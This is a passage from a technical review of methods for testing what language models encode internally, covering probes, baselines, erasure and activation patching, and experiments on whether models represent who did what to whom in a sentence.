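where T is the label and R is the model's representation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and can perform any computation on it. The model computes R from the sentence alone, so R cannot hold more information about the label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different representations, one could in principle work back from R to the sentence, and so R holds exactly as much.

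In a balanced set of reversible sentences, for example, the tiger is the agent half the time, so H(T) is 1 bit. The sentence determines the tiger's role, so it holds 1 bit of information about that role, and so do the model's states for the whole sentence. This is true even of a model with random weights, as long as it gives different sentences different states. We therefore know that the states contain this information before we train any probe.

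On this view, there is no reason to prefer simple probes, because a more accurate probe gives a better estimate of the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues also would not penalize a probe for memorizing, since memorizing is part of knowing a language.

However, their own experiments show how far real probes are from the ideal reader in this argument. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, on parts of speech in eleven languages. The word can be recovered from BERT's states, so in theory they hold at least as much information as the fastText vector. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. The researchers attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from limited data. They conclude that future work should study ease of extraction, a concept that did not yet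 have a rigorous definition.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. Their example is an encrypted message. It holds all the information in the original for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for an ordinary reader. They therefore define information relative to a set V of functions that the reader can compute:

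I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log(probability of the correct label) that any function in V can achieve when it receives X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest value without X. The usable information that X carries about Y is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). If V includes every possible function, this difference is ordinary mutual information. If V includes only linear probes, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

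In the four sentences about the tiger and the panther, for example, a linear probe that receives noun order and voice as separate numbers has 0 bits of usable information about the tiger's role, because its best prediction by this measure is a probability of 0.5 for each label. Once a layer has combined noun order and voice into a single number, the probe has 1 bit.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply to the objection in *Conditional probing* that probing was never meant to measure mutual information. Giving every sentence a unique number would preserve all the mutual information, but almost no probe could use the numbers. I_V is a better target, but it supports a more modest conclusion, that a particular family of probes can extract the role from these states.

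Researchers must then decide how to build the probe. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes building it like the part of the model that receives the states. The paper's probe, built like an attention head, could extract up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about an English sentence's syntax tree from BERT, but much less from an untrained model. An attention head could therefore use most of this information. However, none of BERT's own heads computed weights that closely resembled the tree, and the result doesn't show whether any of them uses the information.

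### Baselines

To judge how easily a probe can extract a role, we need to compare its accuracy with a baseline. A probe's accuracy on word embeddings shows how well the words alone predict the role. Its accuracy on an untrained model shows what the network's architecture makes available without learning. Voita and Titov report both baselines for semantic roles in ELMo, using 66 labels. Their untrained model keeps the trained word embeddings and randomizes the layers above them.

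| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Online code |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 81.1% | 381 kilobits |
| First layer above them, random weights | 84.4% | 365 kilobits |
| First layer above them, trained | 91.9% | 212 kilobits |

The 91.9 per cent accuracy is less impressive given that the words alone allow 81.1 per cent. The code lengths make the effect of training clearer. Compared with the embeddings, the random layer shortens the code by only 16 kilobits, while the trained layer shortens it by 169.

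Surface features, such as noun order, voice and the presence of "by", need their own baseline. The researcher can train the same kind of probe on these features alone. If it does as well as the probe trained on hidden states, accuracy is no evidence that the states contain anything more abstract.

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's can mislead if the baseline and the states contain different information. A state that encoded roles only in sentences whose words suggest the wrong noun would look worse than word embeddings, although it would contain the information they lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the state, and compared the two. They found that part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings persists into deeper layers of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, than ordinary comparisons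 suggest.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) study a model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid, and probe it for intermediate states that its training text never shows. As a baseline, they propose probing the same model for the states that would result if the commands followed different rules. If the alternative rules meet certain conditions, roughly that they are no harder for a probe to learn, higher accuracy on the real rules must be partly due to what the model learned. This baseline is harder to construct for English because, as they point out, it is unclear what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adjective.

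### What a failed probe shows

A probe can also miss information that a network encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A piece's color depends on the combination of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, which is difficult for a linear probe in the same way as the combination of noun order and voice. A probe for "agent" might likewise fail on states that encode the subject and the voice separately.

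Models also represent some properties in more complicated shapes than a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and token positions in concentric layers in an older type of network. A linear classifier can pick out each day on the circle, because a straight line can separate any one point from the others. But it cannot separate an inner ring from an outer one, because any line with the whole inner ring on one side also has part of the outer ring on that side.

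A probe may also fail because it reads the wrong layer or token, or has too little training data. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model's states revealed a path it had not chosen. The probe's accuracy was 2.0 per cent, against 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion doesn't conclude that the model lacked the information, since a failed test is evidence only about the method and the cases tested. A null result is stronger evidence that the information is absent if the same probe, with the same amount of data, can find another property known to be in those states, and if more flexible probes fail too. But flexible probes bring back the original problem, because when they succeed they may have learned the task themselves.

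### Does probe accuracy predict behavior?

If easily extracted structure helps a model, then models with higher probe scores might be expected to handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on:

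- The structural probe learns a linear transformation that makes distances between hidden states match distances between words in the tree.
- The orthogonal structural probe does the same with a rotation and a rescaling.
- The head word probe predicts which word each word depends on.

A generally better model might do well on both the probes and the grammar test, even if the two had nothing else in common. To check this, the researchers also trained a non-syntactic control probe. It takes only pairs of words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their vectors in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors.

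The grammar test was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. In one pair, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is acceptable and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina" is not. A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line across the 32 models,

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

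For the syntactic probes, the score is the share of the tree's links that the probe recovers in BLiMP's acceptable sentences. For the control probe, it is the rank correlation between predicted and actual word distances.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
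| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

Models that scored 10 points higher on the structural probe scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, and the probe score accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP scores between models. If the two scores were unrelated, a slope at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The control probe predicted BLiMP accuracy almost as well as the structural probe.

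BLiMP groups its sets into 13 grammatical phenomena. Agarwal and colleagues found that the structural probe significantly predicted accuracy on only one of them, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Even that result may be a coincidence, because the control probe also significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. The structural probe did not significantly predict accuracy on quantifiers or negative polarity items, the two phenomena closest to scope.

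They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets. In the example about the vase, the critical edge links "prints" to "aggravate" and so identifies the noun that the verb must agree with. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's result on the critical edge matched the model's result on the pair (both right or both wrong) only about 40 to 60 per cent of the time. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each was right. If the probe found 80 per cent of the edges and the model got 60 per cent of the pairs right, their results would match 56 per cent of the time even if they were unrelated.

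The study gives good reason not to rank models' grammatical ability by their probe scores. But Agarwal and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that probing "does not at all predict" performance on such tests. The structural probe results imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, which is compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. With only 32 models, several from the same families, the study could easily miss a moderate relationship.

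The study also probes only for syntax, not for semantic roles or scope. A comparison across models cannot show what happens inside any one of them. All 32 might rely on syntactic structure when they choose between two sentences, but differ in BLiMP accuracy for other reasons, such as how well they handle rare words. To find out, researchers would have to change or remove the syntactic information inside a model and see whether its choices change, which this study did not do.

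## How can one test whether a model uses what a probe finds?

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies only the second unit. For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden units are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but if we replace the 5 in that unit with any other number, the output is still 9.

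Researchers can see which units matter in the toy network by reading its weights. A language model's hidden state passes through many layers before it affects a prediction, so researchers have to intervene by changing the state and observing the output.

### Erasing what the probe reads

The most direct intervention removes the information from the hidden state. A linear probe with two labels reads the state h along a single direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the projection

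h′ = h − (h · w)w

removes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h′ and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that one projection is usually not enough to erase information from a state. Suppose a state stores the tiger's role twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read the role from the second. If the model also relies on the first copy, its performance collapses even though the role is still available. If it relies on the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it uses the role.

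Jiang found this problem in small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far. After each erasure, a retrained probe recovered its original accuracy. In iterative nullspace projection, a more thorough method, the researcher trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance, then deletes all these directions from the running model. Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so the researcher compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

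The two methods led to opposite conclusions. On the odd-or-even task and a second task about reordering, erasing one direction removed at most 4.9 per cent of the networks' accuracy above chance. Erasing the full set removed between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random sets removed less than 4 per cent. The networks therefore did depend on the information. However, many of these erasures stopped at a limit of 100 directions out of 128, when some of the information was still readable. On a third task, about nested brackets, erasing 100 random directions removed 31 to 64 per cent, so Jiang compares smaller sets there.

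Elazar and colleagues applied this kind of erasure to BERT in 2021, under the name amnesic probing. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) reports that BERT relied to varying degrees on parts of speech, syntactic dependencies and types of name when it filled in missing words. But later layers could often recover a property erased in an early layer, probably because BERT also encodes it in a non-linear form. Later methods try to erase non-linear information too, but Jiang notes that protecting against one kind of non-linear probe does not protect against another.

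Davies and colleagues propose changing the property instead of removing it. They train a probe, which can be of any kind, then adjust the hidden state in small steps until the probe gives the opposite label, and pass the adjusted state to the next layer. If the model uses the tiger's role, changing it from "agent" to "patient" in this way should change the model's answer about who threw the punch.

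Both kinds of intervention can also change properties other than the one being tested. In a dataset of active sentences, the agent is always the subject and always comes first. A direction that predicts "agent" there also predicts "subject" and "first position", so erasing it may remove all three. If performance drops, the model uses at least one of them, but we don't know which. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, point out that one often cannot be sure that a change to a hidden state affects only the intended property.

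Another test changes the sentence itself. One program turns the Spanish "el programador talentoso" (the talented male programmer) into "la programadora talentosa" (the talented female programmer) and leaves unrelated words alone. Probes that predicted gender from whole-sentence representations scored above 90 per cent on ordinary sentences but only about 60 per cent when the data included the altered versions. The probes had evidently been relying on words that tend to go with one gender. Altered sentences give a cleaner contrast, but they do not show where in the model the property has its effect.

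### Swapping states between sentences

Activation patching combines a minimal pair of inputs with a change inside the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head or a hidden state.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
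3. Check whether the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. An interchange intervention is the same operation with a more exact prediction. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, matches each of the algorithm's variables to a place in the network, and works out what the output should be after each swap.

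For the toy network, one candidate algorithm adds i and j first and then adds k. With (2, 3, 4) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, replacing the algorithm's first sum with the one from the source gives 9 + 4 = 13. In the network, swapping the first unit leaves the output at 9, and swapping the second gives 15. Neither output is 13, so neither unit corresponds to the first sum, even though the network always adds correctly.

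In general, the hypothesis is that

algorithm(base, variable ← source) = network(base, location ← source)

for every pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two sides agree.

The same method can test whether a model uses semantic roles. Suppose a model completes the base prompt, "The tiger punched the panther. The one who threw the punch was the", with "tiger". The source prompt is the same except that its first sentence is the passive "The panther was punched by the tiger". At some layer, we replace the base run's state at the first full stop with the source run's.

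Both sentences describe the same event, so if the model takes the agent's identity from this state, it should still answer "tiger". The answer also stays "tiger" if the model takes nothing from this state. If it takes only the subject, it will combine the new subject, "panther", with the active voice of the base sentence and answer "panther". If it takes only the voice, it will treat "tiger" as the subject of a passive and also answer "panther".

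One swap therefore cannot separate all four hypotheses, but three can:

| Source sentence | Agent | Subject only | Voice only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panther was punched by the tiger | tiger | panther | panther | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther | panther | tiger | panther | tiger |
| The panther punched the tiger | panther | panther | tiger | tiger |

In these sentences, the subject is always the first noun, and the voice always shows whether the agent comes first or second. Further constructions would be needed to distinguish being the subject from being the first noun, and being the agent from having a particular combination of voice and position, as in a probing dataset.

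A state that the model does not use would still match the "agent" column in one row out of three. Geiger and colleagues therefore look especially closely at pairs where the swap should change the output, because an unused state scores zero on those pairs.

They also compared interchange interventions with probes on a version of BERT trained to judge inferences between sentences with several quantifiers. Probes could read the relation between the two sentences' object phrases from nearly every location tested, even after subtracting accuracy on a control task. The interventions had the predicted effect at only a few locations. So at most locations where probes found this information, the model did not use it, or at least not in the way the algorithm specified.

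### Learning which part of a state to swap

Swapping the whole state at the full stop cannot show whether that state stores the agent itself or stores the subject and the voice separately. In the second case, the swap transfers both, and a later layer can combine them, so the answers still match the "agent" column. To distinguish the two cases, we need to swap only part of the state, and we rarely know in advance which part.

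Distributed alignment search, a later method from Geiger's group, learns the part from data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure. A rotation R re-expresses the state in new coordinates, each of which can mix all the old ones. The method takes the first k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back:

h′ = Rᵀ[(R h_source)₁…ₖ ; (R h_base)ₖ₊₁…d]

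where d is the length of the state. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Training adjusts only R, to minimize the average of −log(probability of the output that the algorithm predicts), and the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs. In the role example, the training targets would come from the "agent" column. A small k makes success more informative, because a state that stored subject and voice as two separate numbers would normally require a swap of at least two directions.

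**Dormant paths.** Since the method searches for any direction that produces the desired output, it can find one that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with another toy network. It turns an input x into the hidden units (x, 0, x) and adds twice the second unit to the third, so the output equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second, which they call dormant, could affect it but is always 0, so the input normally reaches the output only through the third.

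With 3 as the base and 7 as the source, swapping the part of the state that lies along the diagonal between the first two units changes the hidden units to (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The unit that stores the network's value still holds 3, although the output makes it look as if the swap replaced it. The output changed because the swap used the difference in the first unit, which normally has no effect, to activate the dormant second unit.

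Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had traced how attention heads pass on the order of the two names, and had found no significant role for the feed-forward part of layer 8, which processes each token separately. Yet using distributed alignment search, Makelov and colleagues found a direction there that seemed to encode the order. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the average preference, and a larger one reverses it.

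| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction, minus its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feed-forward layer, replacing the activation along the learned direction has a large effect, but replacing the whole activation does not shift the output the expected way. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers by itself also eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the hidden state passes both checks, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that the model uses it.

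Wu and colleagues disputed this critique in a 2024 reply, and what counts as an illusion is debatable. In the toy network, one can rotate the axes so that the "illusory" direction carries the signal and the other two become the disconnected and dormant pair. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but regard GPT-2 as different, because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

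**Overly flexible maps.** A rotation can only find information that lies along straight directions. A more flexible function could find roles encoded in a more complicated shape, but the first toy network shows the danger of such flexibility, even with a map that is still linear. Call the network's hidden units a, b and c, and re-express them as (a, c, b − a − c). The base input (2, 3, 4) then gives (5, 4, 0), and the source (4, 5, 6) gives (9, 6, 0). Swapping the first coordinate gives (9, 4, 0), which translates back into hidden units of 9, 13 and 4. The output is 13, which matches the algorithm that adds i and j first.

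This works for every pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the network does not follow that algorithm. The map has taken i + j from the unit the network ignores and written it into the unit the network uses. No rotation can do this here, but a map that can also stretch and skew the coordinates can.

Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that, with no limit on the map, one can align any network with any algorithm for its task, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different states, and that for every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it. Roughly, a powerful enough map can recover the input from a state, then write in whatever state leads to the required answer.

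Their experiments go further, succeeding even with networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task like the one about Mary and John. A flexible non-linear map gave perfect accuracy even for models with random weights, while linear maps came close to that only in a fully trained model. On a simpler task about equality, however, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map for a candidate algorithm that just copied the first input, apparently because even the non-linear map was too small.

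Large probes have the same problem, because they can learn a task by themselves. Allowing only rotations assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly, but without any restriction, success means little. An untrained copy of the model can at least serve as a baseline, as it can for probes.

### When a patch misses real use

Interventions can also fail to reveal information that a model uses. The state at the full stop may contain the agent's identity, but a later token can also attend directly to "tiger", "punched" and "panther". If we change only one of these sources, the model may get the answer from another. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others, who found backup components that are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another component. The disabled component can then seem unimportant even though the model normally relies on it. Changing several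 places at once can help, but each additional change makes unrelated damage more likely.

In large models, cost is a further problem, because activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Many researchers therefore use a cheaper approximation, attribution patching. If M(a) is the model's score for an answer when a component has activation a, and δ is the change that a patch would make, the true and estimated effects are

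true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast the score changes for small changes in a. One backward pass gives the gradient for all components, but the estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate. Suppose M(a) = a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 = 4.

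Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network rather than to the patched component. They add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. In the example, this term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which corrects the estimate to 8. When they computed the term from the component's own curvature alone, the error exceeded 750 per cent, worse than with no correction. Dividing the size of the second-order term by that of the original estimate gives a warning score. A score near 1, as in the example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. A null result from attribution patching therefore needs checking with an actual patch, at least where the warning score is high.

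### A near-perfect probe without a handle

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a case in which a probe could read a distinction inside a model, but the distinction could not be used to control the model. The model, BAGEL, processes text and images and has separate paths for understanding and generating images. The test questions, all text only, asked either whether a series of steps led back to the starting point or whether a logical expression was true or false. On the understanding path, a linear probe told these two tasks apart with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy at every layer.

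The researchers then looked for directions whose removal would damage spatial reasoning but not other reasoning. They took candidates from the differences between the model's states for text and for images. On the understanding path, removing one direction did not harm the spatial task significantly more than the control task. Removing sixteen lowered accuracy by 19.7 percentage points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on control tasks. They found no selective effect with any number of directions they tried.

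The probe's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the two tasks use different words. When Zhang and colleagues probed only the questions about steps, the probe was 83 per cent accurate on whether the walker ended up ahead of or behind the start, compared with 67 per cent for always giving the more common answer. On whether the final distance was above the median, it was 78 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The directions they removed also differed from those the near-perfect probe used. BAGEL may therefore still use the spatial information. The case shows only that high accuracy did not help anyone find a selective way to control it.

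Conversely, in Qwen3-VL-8B, another model for text and images, the direction with the strongest effect on behavior separated the two tasks only 54 per cent of the time. Random directions averaged 82.5 per cent.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a statistical reason for such mismatches. A standard linear probe uses the direction

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average states of the two classes, and Σ describes how states vary within each class. Suppose the first number in a state is the role plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The classes differ only in the first number, but the best probe subtracts the second to cancel the noise. If we then push the state along the probe's direction, we also change the second number, which the model may use for something unrelated.

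Choosing the direction that best separates the classes is also unreliable. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how models respond to conflicting instructions. The difference between class averages separated the classes best, but adding it to the model's states steered behavior only weakly and led to refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, worked much better.

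### What positive and null results license

If performance collapses after an erasure, and erasing random directions does much less damage, the model needs something in the erased directions. If a patch changes the answer as predicted, the patched state is enough to change it, at least in that context. Either result can occur without the other. In a network based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, Jiang found that swapping one state restored 97.5 per cent of the difference between correct and corrupted runs on the odd-or-even task, although deleting any single direction from that state did not reduce performance.

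A successful swap in the tiger example would justify the claim that, for these prompts, something in the patched state affects the answer in the way the agent's identity should. The claim is stronger if the swap also works on constructions not used to find the direction, and if it fails with random directions and in an untrained model. Comparing it with a swap of the whole component helps rule out a dormant path. Even then, the model might be using another property that coincides with agenthood in all the sentences tested.

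A null result applies only to the intervention tested and the place in the model where it was made. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a probe could read from one model's states whether the next step of a sum involved a carried digit. Moving the state along the probe's direction to the average value for the opposite case did not control the answer. The paper concludes that this direction is not sufficient by itself to control the answer. It does not conclude that carrying is absent from the states or irrelevant to the computation.

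A stronger null result requires evidence that the erasure worked. In one of Jiang's small networks, deleting 23 directions reduced a newly trained probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent (chance is 50), but the network still solved the task. The network therefore did not need a linearly readable answer at that layer, though it could still have used a non-linear encoding there or worked out the answer elsewhere.

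## Can "who did what to whom" be read from a model's internal states?

Probes have been finding semantic roles in language models since at least 2019. They do well on ordinary sentences, where shortcuts are common. On sentences that block the shortcuts, reported accuracies range from 28 to 99 per cent, and much of the variation comes from how researchers define the probe's task.

### Probes on ordinary sentences

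*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which tests for a relation between two parts of a sentence. For "Mary pushed John", the probe receives only the hidden states of "pushed" and "Mary" and must predict which role Mary fills. Any information about the rest of the sentence has to come through those two states.

They measured success with F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones. For the main participants in an event, such as the pusher and the pushed, the probe scored 94.6 on a 24-layer version of BERT and 76.3 on word vectors that don't use context. Context helped less with looser roles such as purpose and cause, where the probe scored 86.9 with it and 76.9 without. It helped least with the kind of properties Dowty proposed, such as awareness and change of state, where the gains on two datasets were 6.2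 and 2.5 points.

Much of the benefit for the main participants may come from neighboring words. Tenney and colleagues also trained a probe on context-free vectors for each word and its neighbors up to two places away. They report that it captured 80 to 90 per cent of ELMo's performance on these roles, presumably meaning ELMo's gain over single words, since a probe on single words already reaches about 80 per cent of ELMo's score. In "the painter was pushed by the chef", the word "by" is two places from "chef", so even this narrow window contains a strong clue that the chef did the pushing.

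In *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, Conia and Navigli (2022) tested whether a probe can predict which roles a sentence expresses from the verb's state alone. Given the state of "pushed", for example, the probe should predict PropBank's Arg0 and Arg1. A linear probe scored 85.7 F1 on BERT and 72.8 on a copy with random weights. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised these scores to 89.4 and 75.9, so most of the improvement came from the probe itself.

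However, "The chef pushed the painter" and "The painter pushed the chef" express the same set of roles, so a probe could get both right without any information about who pushed whom. The encoding also seems to be specific to verbs. A probe trained on verbs scored 63.3 on nouns that imply an action, such as "driver", which is lower than the 68.5 that a probe trained on such nouns achieved with random weights.

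All these scores come from natural text, where grammar is rarely the only clue to who did what to whom. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that readers need grammar to identify the agent in at most 10 to 15 per cent of natural clauses with a subject and an object.

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether probes could tell subjects from objects when the words alone didn't distinguish them. They swapped the two nouns in real sentences, so a sentence about a girl raising her hand became "A hand raises her girl". Although the two versions contain the same words, probes on BERT's later layers classified the nouns in both with high accuracy.

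GPT-2 gave similar results, but the probe must be using something simpler in that case. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its state at "hand" in the swapped sentence reflects only the words "A hand". At most, the probe can detect that no verb has appeared yet. That is usually enough to identify an English subject, but not an agent, because "The painter pushed the chef" and "The painter was pushed by the chef" begin with the same two words.

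### Similar states, opposite roles

Denning and colleagues avoided most of these shortcuts by using reversible sentences and varying the construction. In their first experiment, they wrote 94 active sentences and four variants of each:

| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Construction | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | active | near-synonyms |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive | same |
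| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | active | same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | passive | near-synonyms |

The researchers ran the sentences through BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each sentence they took the state at the final full stop or, in BERT, at a marker that opens the input. They rescaled every hidden unit so that a few highly active ones would not dominate the result, then measured how close each variant was to the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

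In all four models, the internal states for "The lawyer saved the author" were closer to those for "The author saved the lawyer" than to those for "The author was saved by the lawyer". The states therefore reflected the construction more than the roles. This result held across layers and sentences. Denning and colleagues estimate that a new set of sentences would show the same order at least 95 per cent of the time in BERT and between 77 and 91 per cent in Llama 2. Wording mattered too, since both variants were closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer" was.

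People gave the opposite answer. Denning and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). Participants rated the original sentence as more similar to the passive with the same roles than to the active with reversed roles. They rated the reversed active no higher than the variant in which everything had changed.

This experiment measures how prominent roles are in a state, which is different from whether they are present. Suppose a state consists of three numbers, one each for the words, the construction and the roles:

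| Sentence | Words | Construction | Roles | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| The author saved the lawyer | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.78 |

The sentence with reversed roles looks much more similar, even though the third number identifies the roles perfectly. Later layers could use that number and ignore the other two.

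The comparison with people has a related weakness. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that they examined the models' internal states but only the participants' responses. People may notice that a sentence is passive but consider this irrelevant when rating its similarity to another sentence. A closer comparison would look at people's brain activity or ask the models for ratings.

### Searching for roles in part of a state

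Roles might be encoded in only a few hidden units, and the second experiment was designed to find them. Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of sentences about giving, using twelve constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk", "The woman was given the milk by the man" and "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". Each construction appeared twice in a set, once with each person as the giver, which makes 1,200 sentences. (They call the other person the patient, but many linguists would say recipient.)

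They first repeated the similarity test. When two sentences differed in one syntactic feature, such as active or passive voice, same-role pairs were more similar than reversed pairs in every model except BERT. This advantage disappeared when the sentences differed in two or three features, and in GPT-2 it reversed. It also reversed in all four models when the sentences shared every feature, but that comparison is uneven. The paper describes it as covering every pair in a set, which would mean that 12 of the 22 reversed pairs have exactly the same construction and none of the same-role pairs do.

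For the main test, they subtracted one sentence's state from the other's and trained a linear support vector machine to classify the pair as having the same roles or reversed ones. This kind of classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. They trained it on ten of the twelve constructions and tested it on the other two. They did this for every possible choice of two test constructions, which gave 66 tests, or folds, per layer, with 200 pairs in each.

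Many layers beat chance, but most stayed below 60 per cent accuracy. GPT-2's layer 5 did best, averaging about 63 per cent. Its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent across folds and was at or below chance in nearly 35 per cent of them. A lack of information alone would not explain a score as low as 32 per cent, so the classifier had probably learned a cue that pointed to the wrong answer in the new constructions.

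Classifiers trained on attention weights did better. For each of BERT's 144 heads, the researchers took ten attention weights between the verb, the two people and the object. They joined the weights for two sentences end to end and trained the same kind of classifier on them. The best head, in layer 11, reached 79 per cent accuracy, with little variation between folds. In most constructions, the attention weights from the verb and the object were higher for the agent than for the other person, whichever of the two was the subject.

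Denning and colleagues compare these figures with a human score of 70.3 per cent, the share of participants who rated same-role pairs as more similar than reversed pairs, for sentences that differed in one or two features. The participants were rating general similarity, and people asked directly who gave the milk would probably do much better. The 79 per cent therefore does not show that BERT's attention head identifies roles better than people do.

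### A poor question for a linear classifier

The same-or-different task has a problem that Denning and colleagues do not discuss, and the analysis that follows is not theirs. Suppose a model encodes the giver perfectly along one direction, as +1 for the man and −1 for the woman. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's gives four cases:

| Giver in first sentence | Giver in second sentence | Difference | Correct answer |
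|---|---|---|---|
| man (+1) | man (+1) | 0 | same |
| woman (−1) | woman (−1) | 0 | same |
| man (+1) | woman (−1) | +2 | reversed |
| woman (−1) | man (+1) | −2 | reversed |

The reversed pairs lie on both sides of the same-role pairs, but a linear classifier has only one threshold. If it labels every difference above 1 "reversed", it gets the first three cases right and the last one wrong. If all four cases are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent, even though the model encodes the giver perfectly. Squaring the difference would separate the two kinds of pair, giving 0 for same-role pairs and 4 for reversed ones, but a linear classifier cannot square its input.

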